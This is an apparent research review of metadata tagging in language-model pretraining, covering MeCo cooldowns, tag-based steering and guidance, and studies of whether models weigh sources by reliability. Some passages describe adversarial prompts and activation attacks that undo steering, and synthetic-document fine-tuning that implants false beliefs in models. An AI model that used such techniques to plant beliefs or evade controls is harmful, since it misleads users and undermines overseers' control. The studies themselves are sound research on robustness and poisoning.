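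Fan and colleagues at EPFL, who failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, found the opposite order. The two setups also differ in what counts as untagged. The Princeton group used bare text, while Fan and colleagues put a pair of empty markers before untagged documents and test questions. In interleaved training, a tenth of the data carries these empty markers, so the model can learn that they mean "source not given".

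The test format may have put MeCo at a disadvantage in the EPFL experiments. Fan and colleagues describe the cooldown data in their MeCo run as standard text. If that text had no markers, the model had only seen markers with a URL between them, so the test input was unfamiliar. Testing the same model on bare questions would show whether the format affected its results.

Interleaving has beaten standard training at both institutions, while a cooldown has done so only at Princeton. This slightly favours interleaving, but these experiments don't establish that either method gives better final scores.

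### The length of the cooldown

The differences between cooldown lengths are also too small to rank them with confidence. The scores for 10% and 20% differ by 0.1 points, which is well within the noise. The drop to 56.2 at 30% is harder to judge, because it is several times the standard deviation of 0.1 found in the noise check, but that check left out most sources of error. CommonsenseQA alone accounts for more than half of the drop from 10% to 30%, and the standard model's score on that benchmark rose by 4.2 points in the last tenth of training.

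The model with a 30% cooldown averaged half a point more than the standard model, even though it trained on 112 billion tagged tokens, compared with 144 billion for the MeCo model. A long cooldown could plausibly hurt because it leaves less time for tagged training, but this experiment is good evidence that the length doesn't need careful tuning within this range.

Gao and colleagues didn't report a cooldown shorter than 10%, so the minimum is unknown. They also warn that the best length may depend on model size, the amount of training and the corpus. It's unclear whether the length should be a percentage of training at all. If a model needs a fixed number of untagged tokens, 16 billion might be enough in a much larger run too. In a run of 17 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.1%, whereas 10% would be 1.7 trillion tokens. Testing a few short cooldowns from one tagged checkpoint would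 help settle this.

### Which method is easier to use

During pretraining, developers regularly test checkpoints to see whether the run is going well. This takes less compute with interleaving, because each MeCo checkpoint needs its own cooldown before it works without tags. The cooldowns for the eight intermediate checkpoints that the Princeton group tested took 128 billion extra training tokens, 80% as many as the main run. At the group's reported speed, this would have used about 1,230 GPU hours. A developer could save most of that by testing fewer checkpoints or testing them with tags, though tests with tags don't show how well the model will work without them.

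A cooldown lets developers wait until near the end of training to choose the untagged text, whereas interleaving requires them to choose it at the start. With a cooldown, they can also keep the last tagged checkpoint and train several versions from it, each with different cooldown data.

Castillo and colleagues avoid both methods by using their model's own feature predictions in place of a missing label. After each segment of roughly 256 tokens, the model feeds some of the most likely features back in as "present" and some of the least likely as "absent", usually about a dozen of each.

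This turns the model's prediction of what comes next into a list that a developer can read and change. But unless someone changes it, the list still depends on the preceding text, so a misleading prompt can influence it. Taking the most and least likely features also exaggerates the model's initial prediction. If a feature should appear in 30% of continuations, this rule might leave it out nearly every time.

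### Tags in a production model

*Step 3.5 Flash*, which StepFun published in February 2026, describes the clearest case of tags in a production model. StepFun masked the loss on its readable tags, as MeCo does, but only after roughly 3.8 trillion tokens. Until then, it trained on the full sequence $s$, which is the tag $M$ followed by the document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

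Leaving the tag unmasked adds its loss, $-\log p(M)$, to the masked loss. To reduce this added loss, the model has to learn how common each tag is, such as what share of documents are English web pages or Chinese books. StepFun's model was therefore learning the base rates of different kinds of text for a little over a fifth of pretraining. MeCo masks its tags from the start and doesn't teach these base rates directly until the cooldown. StepFun doesn't mention base rates among its reasons, and nobody has shown that knowing them helps a model work without tags.

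StepFun kept the tags in the context after changing the loss, and its description of the method doesn't mention a later stage without them. The model still works without tags. The prompts StepFun published for testing the base model contain none, and the model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Base, which has about three times as many parameters, scored lower.

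The StepFun model may have avoided the always-tagged Princeton model's failure for several reasons. StepFun may have removed the tags late in training without describing it, or some of its training text may never have had them. A model with 196 billion parameters may also be less affected by a missing tag than one with 1.6 billion. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a published comparison between tagged and untagged training.

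*Step 3.5 Flash* seems to be the only 2025 or 2026 report on a production model to describe such tags. Commercial developers reveal little about how they format their training data, so others may use tags without disclosing it.

Language models are still usually trained on bare text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents an open training run in which about 80% of the data came from the web, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the corpora that the Princeton and EPFL groups used. The developers separated documents with only an end-of-text marker, cut the text into windows of 4,096 tokens, and let the model attend across document boundaries. A random seed fixes the document order, so another group could repeat the run with tags in the same order. That would be a fairly clean test of the method on 400 billion tokens.

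### How untagged text could set the default

Without a tag, the correct prediction is a weighted mixture over sources. The weights depend on how common each source is and how well it fits the prompt. If $\pi(f)$ is the share of source $f$ in the untagged text and $c$ is the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(f \mid c) = \frac{\pi(f)\, p(c \mid f)}{\sum_g \pi(g)\, p(c \mid g)}.$$

Tagged training teaches the model what each source is like, which is the factor $p(c \mid f)$. The untagged text supplies the shares.

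To see what this could do, take the encyclopedia and the joke forum from earlier, where some word had probability 0.6 in the encyclopedia and 0.1 in the forum. Suppose the two sources are equally common in the tagged phase, and compare a cooldown with the same mix to one that is 90% encyclopedia. An ideal predictor would give the word these probabilities:

| Prompt | Even cooldown | Cooldown with 90% encyclopedia |
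|---|---|---|
| No tag, fits both sources equally well | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| No tag, 20 times as likely in the joke forum | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Joke-forum tag | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The cooldown has its largest effect when the prompt gives no clue to its source. It has less effect when the prompt reads like text from the joke forum, and none when a tag identifies the source. In principle, then, developers could train a model on text that they don't want it to imitate by default, and use the cooldown to reduce that text's influence without making the model forget it.

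This inference applies to an ideal predictor. A real network might adjust its weights only partly during a short cooldown at a low learning rate. It might also lose the ability to write jokes, or write encyclopedia prose even when the prompt contains the joke-forum tag. If the cooldown left out joke-forum text, the formula would give that source no weight for any untagged prompt, but a brief cooldown probably wouldn't push a network that far.

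MeCo doesn't test the idea, because its cooldown uses fresh documents from the same corpus. The mix of documents stays about the same, and the model only has to learn to work without tags. The experiment does show that a short untagged phase can have a large effect on untagged behaviour, since the MeCo model scored 26.6 points higher than the always-tagged model on CommonsenseQA. It also kept responding to tags after the cooldown, so it hadn't lost what it had learned about them.

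Some evidence suggests that the content of late training affects a model's abilities. When Li and colleagues continued training the finished MeCo model, ordinary DCLM text lowered its average score, but the same amount of text from the better-rated half of the corpus left it about the same. StepFun also reports better results on many benchmarks after reducing overrepresented kinds of web page late in pretraining. StepFun calls this stage a cooldown too, but doesn't use the word to mean removing tags.

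None of these results concern dispositions, such as whether a model tends to be hostile or to agree with false claims. Gao and colleagues measured the toxicity of 4,096 samples written without a tag, but tried only one kind of cooldown data. No published experiment appears to have varied the content of an untagged cooldown and measured the model's default dispositions.

Such an experiment would take little compute. Each 16-billion-token cooldown would start from the same tagged checkpoint and, at MeCo's scale, take about 150 GPU hours. Researchers could vary the mix of sources between cooldowns, then test the resulting models on vague prompts, on prompts that clearly resemble one source, and on prompts with tags. They would also need to finish a standard model on each mix, because any model tends to shift towards the text it was trained on last. Only a larger shift in the tagged models would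 show that tagged training makes the default easier to set.

The cooldown also comes well before the end of training for most models that people use. After pretraining, for example, StepFun trained its model on about 750 billion more tokens to improve its long-context and agent skills. It then fine-tuned the model on another 7 billion tokens of example tasks, and finally used reinforcement learning. These stages also change a model's default behaviour and could easily outweigh the cooldown's effect on it.

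## Experiments on steering with a chosen source at inference

A model trained with tags learns what text from many sources is like, so a user should be able to steer it by putting a chosen tag before the prompt. Keskar and colleagues built CTRL for this purpose, and Korbak and colleagues used their "good" token in the same way. Steering would less obviously work with MeCo, because the last tenth of its training contains no tags.

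Tags can still strongly change the subject and style of open-ended text after the cooldown, but they usually change average benchmark scores by less than a point. Models trained without tags respond to them too, and in some experiments this accounts for most of the effect.

### Invented URLs for benchmark questions

Gao and colleagues made up a URL to suit each of their ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA. They didn't try alternatives, because picking the URLs that scored best would have fitted them to the test questions. They put the same URLs before five-shot prompts for the two main 1.6-billion-parameter models. The average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 for MeCo and from 55.7 to 55.8 for the standard model.

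The results for individual benchmarks make this contrast look weaker. The bottom row but one follows from the averages and is approximate.

| Benchmark | Change in standard model | Change in MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −1.3 | −1.5 |
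| PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, total | about −1 | about +2 |
| **Average of all ten** | **+0.1** | **+0.5** |

The URL helped both models about equally on TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, the benchmarks where it made the most difference, so tagged training can't explain those gains. Most of MeCo's advantage comes from the last three benchmarks, where it totals three points and could easily be noise.

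### Real URLs and short prompts

A tag should matter more when the prompt gives few other clues to its source. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving the MeCo model zero-shot questions with a real URL, either boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, or www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. The last row of the table shows the model's untagged five-shot scores for comparison.

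| Tag before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| None, with five solved examples | 75.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 51.2 |

The trivia site gave the best zero-shot score on all four benchmarks, and the message board gave the worst. On CommonsenseQA, the trivia URL raised the score by 6.2 points, about two-thirds of the improvement from adding five solved examples. On OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, it helped more than the examples did. These results are consistent with the idea that tags and examples help in some of the same ways. The model may associate a trivia site's name with short questions and answers as much as with reliable facts, so these scores are not enough to conclude that it treats the site as reliable.

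Gao and colleagues attribute a six-point gain on zero-shot CommonsenseQA to the invented URL factquizmaster.com in their introduction, but their results table lists that gain under a real one, factmonster.com. The invented URL raised the five-shot OpenBookQA score from 51.2 to 51.6, or two questions in 500. The evidence that an invented URL can steer the model is therefore much weaker than it appears from the introduction.

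The zero-shot experiment also lacks a control, because Gao and colleagues don't give scores for the standard model with the same two URLs. That model could also have gained several points on CommonsenseQA. Running the released models on these four benchmarks would settle this with little compute.

### The toxicity test

Gao and colleagues tested whether a tag could make harmful output less likely in open-ended text. They sampled 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, starting the model with either only the marker that begins every document or that marker and the tag en.wikipedia.org. They scored the passages with Detoxify, a classifier trained to recognize toxic language on nearly two million comments labelled by people.

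The Wikipedia tag lowered the average toxicity scores of both the standard model and MeCo, and MeCo's fell further. Gao and colleagues describe the reduction from the tag as several-fold. This is better evidence of steering than the benchmark averages because the effect is large and the standard model serves as a control, which the benchmark averages lacked.

The toxicity result is weaker evidence that a tag makes a model safer to use. With no prompt and no tag, a model writes something like a random web page, and some web pages are abusive. With the Wikipedia tag, it writes something like an encyclopedia article, perhaps about a river. Toxicity could fall just because the subject has changed. A better test would prompt the model with the same heated forum argument, with and without the tag, and compare how abusive the continuations are.

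### Making a tag count for more

*Classifier-free guidance* amplifies a tag's effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The technique came from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) used it to make ordinary language models follow their prompts more closely. They found improvements in question answering, reasoning, code and translation, comparable to doubling a model's size. When people evaluated the assistant GPT4All, they preferred the version with guidance in 75% of judgements.

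Fan and colleagues combined guidance with tags in their first EPFL study. A language model produces a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Guidance changes the logits:

$$\text{guided} = \text{untagged} + \gamma\,(\text{tagged} - \text{untagged}).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\gamma = 0$ the tag has no effect, at $\gamma = 1$ the result is ordinary conditional inference, and values above 1 strengthen the tag's effect further. Negative values push the text away from the tag. The model makes two predictions for every token, so guidance roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text.

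Take the word that had probability 0.6 with the encyclopedia tag and 0.35 without it, and suppose that only one other word could come next. The difference between the two words' logits is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ with the tag and $\ln(0.35/0.65) = -0.62$ without it. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the guided difference is

$$-0.62 + 1.5 \times (0.41 + 0.62) \approx 0.92,$$

which gives the word a probability of 0.71. At $\gamma = 4$ it would be 0.97. In a real encyclopedia the word appears 60% of the time, so guidance has overshot. It exaggerates whatever sets the chosen source apart from text in general, which can be useful but makes the output less and less like the source.

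In one of the EPFL examples, Fan and colleagues gave their model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with the topic "Fashion & Beauty" and the format "Personal Blog". At $\gamma = 1$, the model wrote that the assassins feared Caesar as a threat to their power, then moved on to Roman clothing. At $\gamma = 2$ the reason became "his taste in makeup", and at $\gamma = 4$ it was that "he wore too much jewelry". The topic tag controlled the subject very effectively, but at the two higher values of $\gamma$ the model's explanation was false.

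A reasonable-looking medical tag also steered the text towards medicine without making it accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the tag medicalxpress.com with the prompt "Paris is known for", the model credited the city with the discovery of insulin and X-rays, which were discoveries made in Toronto and Würzburg.

### Which tags steer best

Fan and colleagues first tried tags without guidance, on five-shot benchmarks. They chose a URL or a topic and format by hand for each benchmark, and used "Quality Score: 5" throughout for the model trained on quality scores. The average rose from 47.8 to 48.3 with URLs, from 46.7 to 47.5 with topics and formats, and from 46.6 to 47.0 with quality scores. The gain from URLs matches MeCo's.

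CommonsenseQA accounts for almost the whole gain from quality scores and nearly half of the gain from topics. Without tags, both models had scored below the model with standard training on that benchmark, so the tags mostly recovered a loss. Fan and colleagues don't report how a standard model scores with the same tags in this test.

They couldn't use these benchmarks to test guidance, because multiple-choice scoring relies on the model's probabilities, which guidance distorts. Instead, they had the models continue 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, for 64 tokens each. GPT-4o gave each continuation a single score from 1 to 10 covering coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance. They used $\gamma = 1.5$, chosen by comparing ratings at several guidance strengths.

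| Prompts and tag | Tagged model, no tag | Tagged model, guided | Standard model, no tag | Standard model, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, URL | 8.19 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History, URL | 5.70 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
| History, quality score | 5.36 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

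Topic and format tags worked best. With guidance, they raised the tagged model's rating by 1.06 points on health and 1.80 on history, leaving it more than a point above the standard model on both. Without guidance, tags of every kind changed the tagged models' ratings by at most 0.3 points.

The evidence for the other tags is mixed. On history prompts, guidance with a URL or a quality score helped the standard model more than the tagged one, and with the quality score the standard model was rated 0.59 points higher. The ratings are also noisy, since the standard model without a tag is the same in all three history rows but its rating ranges from 4.88 to 5.52. Differences of half a point are therefore weak evidence, though the lead from topic and format tags is probably real.

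These were the fixed categories that had no effect on five-shot benchmarks when the model ran without them. A tag can be good for steering without saving data, because it only has to identify a kind of text that the model can already write, whereas saving data requires changing what the model learns about language or the world. Fixed categories suit steering well, since every label covers many documents and a user can choose "Health" without knowing which websites were in the corpus. Fan and colleagues found that changing the topic had an obvious effect and changing the format had a subtler one.

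GPT-4o judged whether a continuation was good, not whether it resembled the tag's source, so the ratings don't directly measure steering. The printed examples do show that resemblance, but Fan and colleagues chose them as illustrations. A blind test in which a judge guesses the tag from the text would measure how much control users have.

### Geographic tags and questions with two right answers

*MAPLE*, from a group at George Mason University, most cleanly measures what tagged pretraining adds to steering. It uses questions whose answers depend on the country, such as one about kindergarten programmes whose answer might be "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. A model that always gives the American answer would look accurate if tested only on the United States, so the group asked each question twice, with a different country in the tag each time.

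The test has 1,700 such pairs, covering 17 countries. The questions never name the country, and each has four possible answers. The main measure is whether the model *switches*, meaning that it rates the Canadian answer above the American one with the Canada tag and reverses that order with the United States tag. A stricter measure also requires the model to rate both correct answers above the other options. Three people checked a sample of 50 pairs, and a majority accepted 46 of them.

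| Model | Tags at inference only | Tags in pretraining and at inference | Added by pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | +1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | +2.77 points |

Most of the switching comes from the information in the prompt. Models that had never trained with tags switched 78% as often as the tagged model at the smaller size and 89% as often at the larger. Without tags at inference, the rate is zero for every model because the two prompts are identical.

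The benefit of tagged pretraining grows with model size in percentage points, as the paper emphasizes, but the relative improvement falls from 29% to 13%. The results also can't establish a trend, because they cover two model sizes with different prompts. Both prompts contain URL, country and continent fields, followed by a plain instruction. For a question about Sri Lanka, the smaller model's instruction is that the question is about Sri Lanka, and the larger model's is to answer for Sri Lanka and not for a different country. An untagged model can follow such sentences without any training on metadata, which may be why tags at inference accounted for so much of the improvement.

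The benefit is also uncertain because it amounts to about 30 extra pairs out of 1,700 at one model size and 47 at the other, and the group trained each model only once. However, the tagged models' accuracy fell as the group replaced more of the correct tags with wrong ones, which makes it more plausible that the models use their tags.

Some larger figures in the paper combine the effect of tags in pretraining with the effect of tags at inference. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose by 6.7 points at the smaller model size and 9.2 at the larger, but this compares a model with tags at both stages to one with no tags at either. The untagged model has no indication of which country the question is about, so the gain is little evidence of what tags in pretraining contribute. The same problem affects the reported gains on other benchmarks of cultural knowledge.

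With the tags supplied only at inference, Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary open model, switched on 25.3% of pairs, about as often as the tagged 3-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.2-3B switched on 16.2%, and some other recent open base models of similar size switched on less than 4%. The comparison isn't controlled, because these models trained on different and usually much larger corpora, but it suggests that a developer can get country-specific answers without tagged pretraining.

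### Larger models and instruction tuning

The MeCo, EPFL and MAPLE steering tests mostly use base models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. A base model continues text and has no training in following instructions, so a tag is one of the few ways to tell it what kind of text to write. A modern assistant can follow a request to answer like an encyclopedia. Evidence from larger and instruction-tuned models is therefore important for judging whether tags are useful in practice.

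Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), a group led from NVIDIA, tested steering at inference in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model grade training documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before the documents. In some runs they instead used a written critique of one or two sentences, which worked even better. At inference, the user supplies a label or critique that describes the desired output.

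They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens, labeling only the mathematics and code. Its zero-shot average was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for standard training. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The standard model could also use the labels at inference, so having a label in the prompt doesn't explain the difference. The approach also worked when they continued training a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, with gains of up to 10.3 points on a coding test.

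This steering effect is much larger than any found in URL experiments, but it disappears without the label. When Cui and colleagues continued training an early checkpoint with labels and then tested it without them, its results closely matched those of standard training. As with MAPLE's geographic tags, users therefore benefit only when the label is supplied. A developer could add the "high" label automatically for every user, since nearly everyone wants it. Choosing a good URL for each question would be harder to automate.

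The effect was smaller with instruction tuning. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three sets of example conversations, with a quality label in the system message, where developers put standing instructions. Average scores were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with standard training. They attribute the smaller gains to the data, which developers had already filtered heavily, leaving less difference in quality for the labels to mark.

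MAPLE's chat models showed a similar pattern. After instruction tuning, the tagged 3-billion-parameter model switched on 13.6% of pairs, down from about 25%. At 1 billion parameters, the rate fell from 8.2% to 6.5%. The chat models used a different prompt format, which may explain part of the drop.

In both studies, the fine-tuning examples carried tags too. This shows that developers can keep a tag working by continuing to train with it, but most developers would instruction-tune a MeCo model on ordinary conversations without URLs, which neither study tested. This could teach the model to ignore a URL at the top of the prompt, or to treat it as something the user wants to discuss. Researchers could test this with little compute by tuning the released MeCo model on such conversations and repeating the toxicity experiment.

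### When the text contradicts the tag

The main weakness of a tag is that it is only one part of the prompt, and enough contrary text elsewhere in the prompt can outweigh it. Forum posts sometimes begin with a Wikipedia address, and Wikipedia pages sometimes quote forums, so a model may learn to treat the tag as strong but fallible evidence. The encyclopedia example has so far simplified this by treating the tag as conclusive.

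Suppose the tag sets the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the encyclopedia, and that every sentence written in the style of the joke forum divides those odds by five. The word with probability 0.6 in the encyclopedia and 0.1 in the forum then has these probabilities:

| Joke-forum sentences after the tag | Odds of encyclopedia | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.32 |
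| 5 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.12 |

After five sentences, the tag has almost no effect. Guidance doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the difference between the tagged and untagged predictions, and that difference is tiny by then. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the word's probability would still be only 0.12.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much contrary text it takes to cancel the effect of a URL tag. The published tests include little text that could work against the tag. The toxicity samples started from an empty prompt and ran for at most 128 tokens. In the EPFL ratings, the topic tags matched the prompts and the continuations were 64 tokens long. The Caesar example shows a tag outweighing one neutral half-sentence, but a user in a long conversation may write thousands of words, and an attacker can choose them to work against the tag.

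### A separate channel for control

Castillo and colleagues designed their MANCELLE models to deal with this weakness. A separate encoder network processes the features of the upcoming text, and the part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output but not change it. The developer can also set the features again for each new segment of text, whereas a URL appears once and gets further away as the text grows.

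They also changed the training documents to make the model rely more on the features. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they replaced the continuation with text from another document, so the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next.

The group tested steering with concepts from an existing benchmark, in which a language model rates how clearly a concept appears in a reply, how fluent the reply is, and whether it follows the user's instruction. They compared MANCELLE, their 3-billion-parameter model, with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that they fine-tuned on much of the same conversation data. MANCELLE steered more strongly than standard methods applied to Pythia after training, but less strongly than a version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt. MANCELLE roughly matched the steering strength of prompted Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two much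 more capable models, but its replies were worse overall.

MANCELLE's advantage appeared when the prompt contained adversarial text meant to undo the steering. In one test, it kept about 90% of its original concept score, while prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 kept 26% and 19%. Pythia fine-tuned to follow steering instructions kept 85%, so such training already provides much of the protection. Stronger attacks widened the gap. When the attacker could optimize its input using the model's internal workings, MANCELLE kept 81% or more, and the fine-tuned Pythia models kept 33% to 42%.

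A smaller experiment controlled the training data better by comparing a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE model with a conventional model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data. After the attacks, MANCELLE's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83. The conventional model had no encoder to process the features, so the comparison supports the design as a whole but can't show how much of the benefit comes from the separate channel and how much from pretraining on labelled text. Adding a model trained with the same features written into its text as ordinary tags would separate the two.

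If an attacker can alter the model's internal activations directly, the protection that steering provides weakens about as much as it does with other methods. Castillo and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the features that the model predicts for itself.

The model also does slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most of the reported benchmarks, including MMLU (35.0% against 38.6%). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to training on the same data nearly ten times, which they did because labelling and storing more data would have cost too much. With that much repetition, labelling took 5% to 10% of their computing budget. They estimate that if every document appeared only once, labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

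## Fine-tuning studies of whether models weigh sources by reliability or genre

A tag can steer a model towards a source's subject and style without affecting whether the model treats the source's claims as true. A model might learn that pages tagged "en.wikipedia.org" are usually accurate and that pages tagged "fanfiction.net" are fiction. Or it might learn only that pages with the same tag belong together, which was enough to produce the benchmark gain with hashed URLs. If tags do affect belief, a model could learn from unreliable text without repeating its errors.

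Nobody seems to have tested whether models weigh sources by reliability or genre when pretraining includes URLs. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments and tests of finished models. In this literature, a model "believes" a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true. Models learn to favour a source when the rest of the training data supports its claims, but they mostly ignore labels that merely describe a document as credible or false.

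### What a site name reveals about a claim

Two of the larger sites in DCLM, fanfiction.net and urbandictionary.com, have fairly clear genres. Fans publish stories about existing characters on the first, and users define slang on the second. Each site supplies about 0.15% of the documents. If the stories are as long as the average document, a MeCo run with 144 billion tagged tokens includes roughly 200 million from fanfiction.net, which should be plenty for a model to learn what such a page looks like.

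The site name is still a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. A story on fanfiction.net can say that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland and then say that a dragon lives under its castle. Wikipedia describes the plot of a novel in the same factual tone as the casualties of a war. Suppose half the statements on a site concern everyday background, and 98% of those are true, while the other half concern the story, and 42% of those are true. The site's average of 70% is too low for the first kind and too high for the second, and the wording of a sentence usually shows which kind it is.

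Next-token training also rewards a model for predicting the text of a page, whether that text is fact or fiction. Knowing what is true helps only indirectly, when claims on one page help to predict other pages.

The size of this incentive is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, and that other pages agree with a certain source a fraction $a$ of the time. A model that ignores the source loses 1 bit whenever another page gives the answer. A model that gives the source's answer probability $a$ saves, on average,

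$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits per mention. The saving is zero if other pages agree half the time, 0.19 bits at 75%, 0.53 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 100%. So training gives a model a reason to weigh sources, but only if the rest of the corpus agrees with some sources more than others.

### Sources with a track record

Two early fine-tuning experiments tested whether models respond to this incentive. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source. Depending on the run, these matched TechNews for 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the 40 chatbots and BusinessNews for the rest.

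The test used the other 20 chatbots, for which the model had seen only the two conflicting descriptions. Whenever one source had the better record, the model learned to recall that source's version. The model didn't have to act on the description, and early attempts to test whether it would were inconclusive. All the data was in one round of training, so the experiment can't show whether a source's record changed how the model learned new claims or only which claim it recalled afterwards.

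In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) separated these possibilities by training in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two tags, which were random strings with no initial meaning. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

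In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. Afterwards, it answered questions about an alias better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 repetitions. Favouring that tag did not lower the loss in the second stage, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text.

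The effect depended on how often the tag agreed with the questions. At 50%, the model didn't distinguish between the tags. At 95%, the tag outweighed direct evidence, and false definitions with the usually reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data at once. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a tag's bad record reduces learning than that a good record increases it.

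They also trained probes on the model's activations while it answered questions. In the standard set-up, the probes couldn't detect which tag had come with an alias's definition. So the tag seems to affect what the model stores during training, and the model probably doesn't retrieve the source later and weigh its reliability when answering. An effect on what the model stores could survive a cooldown.

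It is less clear how far this applies to web text. On the direct naming test, the effect appeared only when the famous person's name came last in the definition, whereas web pages state facts in every order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in other language models, a very small language model trained from scratch, and an image classifier. But all their datasets were artificial, and they list real training data as an open problem.

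### Credible names and technical language

Later work tested whether documents persuade models more when they merely look credible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on machine-written articles, textbook passages and similar documents that all assume some false claim. One claim in the study was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers usually trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages.

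They then rewrote the documents about each claim in four ways and trained a model on each version:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | None |
| Believable but invented people and institutions | None |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | None |
| Everyday language instead of technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

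The exception is hard to interpret. Belief fell most on a test that showed the model a true and a false account, both in technical language. Plain-language documents may have prepared the model less well for that test. The rewriting also made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues conclude that credibility matters much less than whether the documents state the claim directly and agree with each other.

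This is good evidence that a famous name adds little when thousands of documents repeat the same claim, but weaker evidence that models ignore credibility altogether. Each model saw only one version of the documents, so a credible source never contradicted a less credible one. So much repetition could also hide a modest effect of credibility. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a comparison in that range would be more sensitive than one at 40,000.

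In the same project, Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless marker in front of every synthetic document and masked it from the loss, as MeCo does with URLs. With the marker, the model brought up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations but believed it about as deeply.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues found that training on false documents made models believe them even when a warning preceded every document, which should be much harder to ignore than a missing affiliation. The warning said that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were false. When asked about such a document, the models easily recognized that it was untrustworthy.

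The disclaimers lowered belief in "egregious" claims, which contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, and making the disclaimers more conspicuous didn't help.

One kind of warning did work, an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with this instruction, instead of on documents. When they removed the instruction, the model did not treat the claims as true. They suggest that training changed a role-playing part of the model without affecting its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the instruction already contained the claims, so the model could give the right replies without storing the claims. The same kind of instruction was only partly effective in front of documents.

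In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another described an invented dentist in Portland, and smaller sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. In the labelled runs, text before and after each document stated strongly that its contents were untrue.

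The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false. Higher is better:

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as untrue | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unlabelled documents, edited gradients | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

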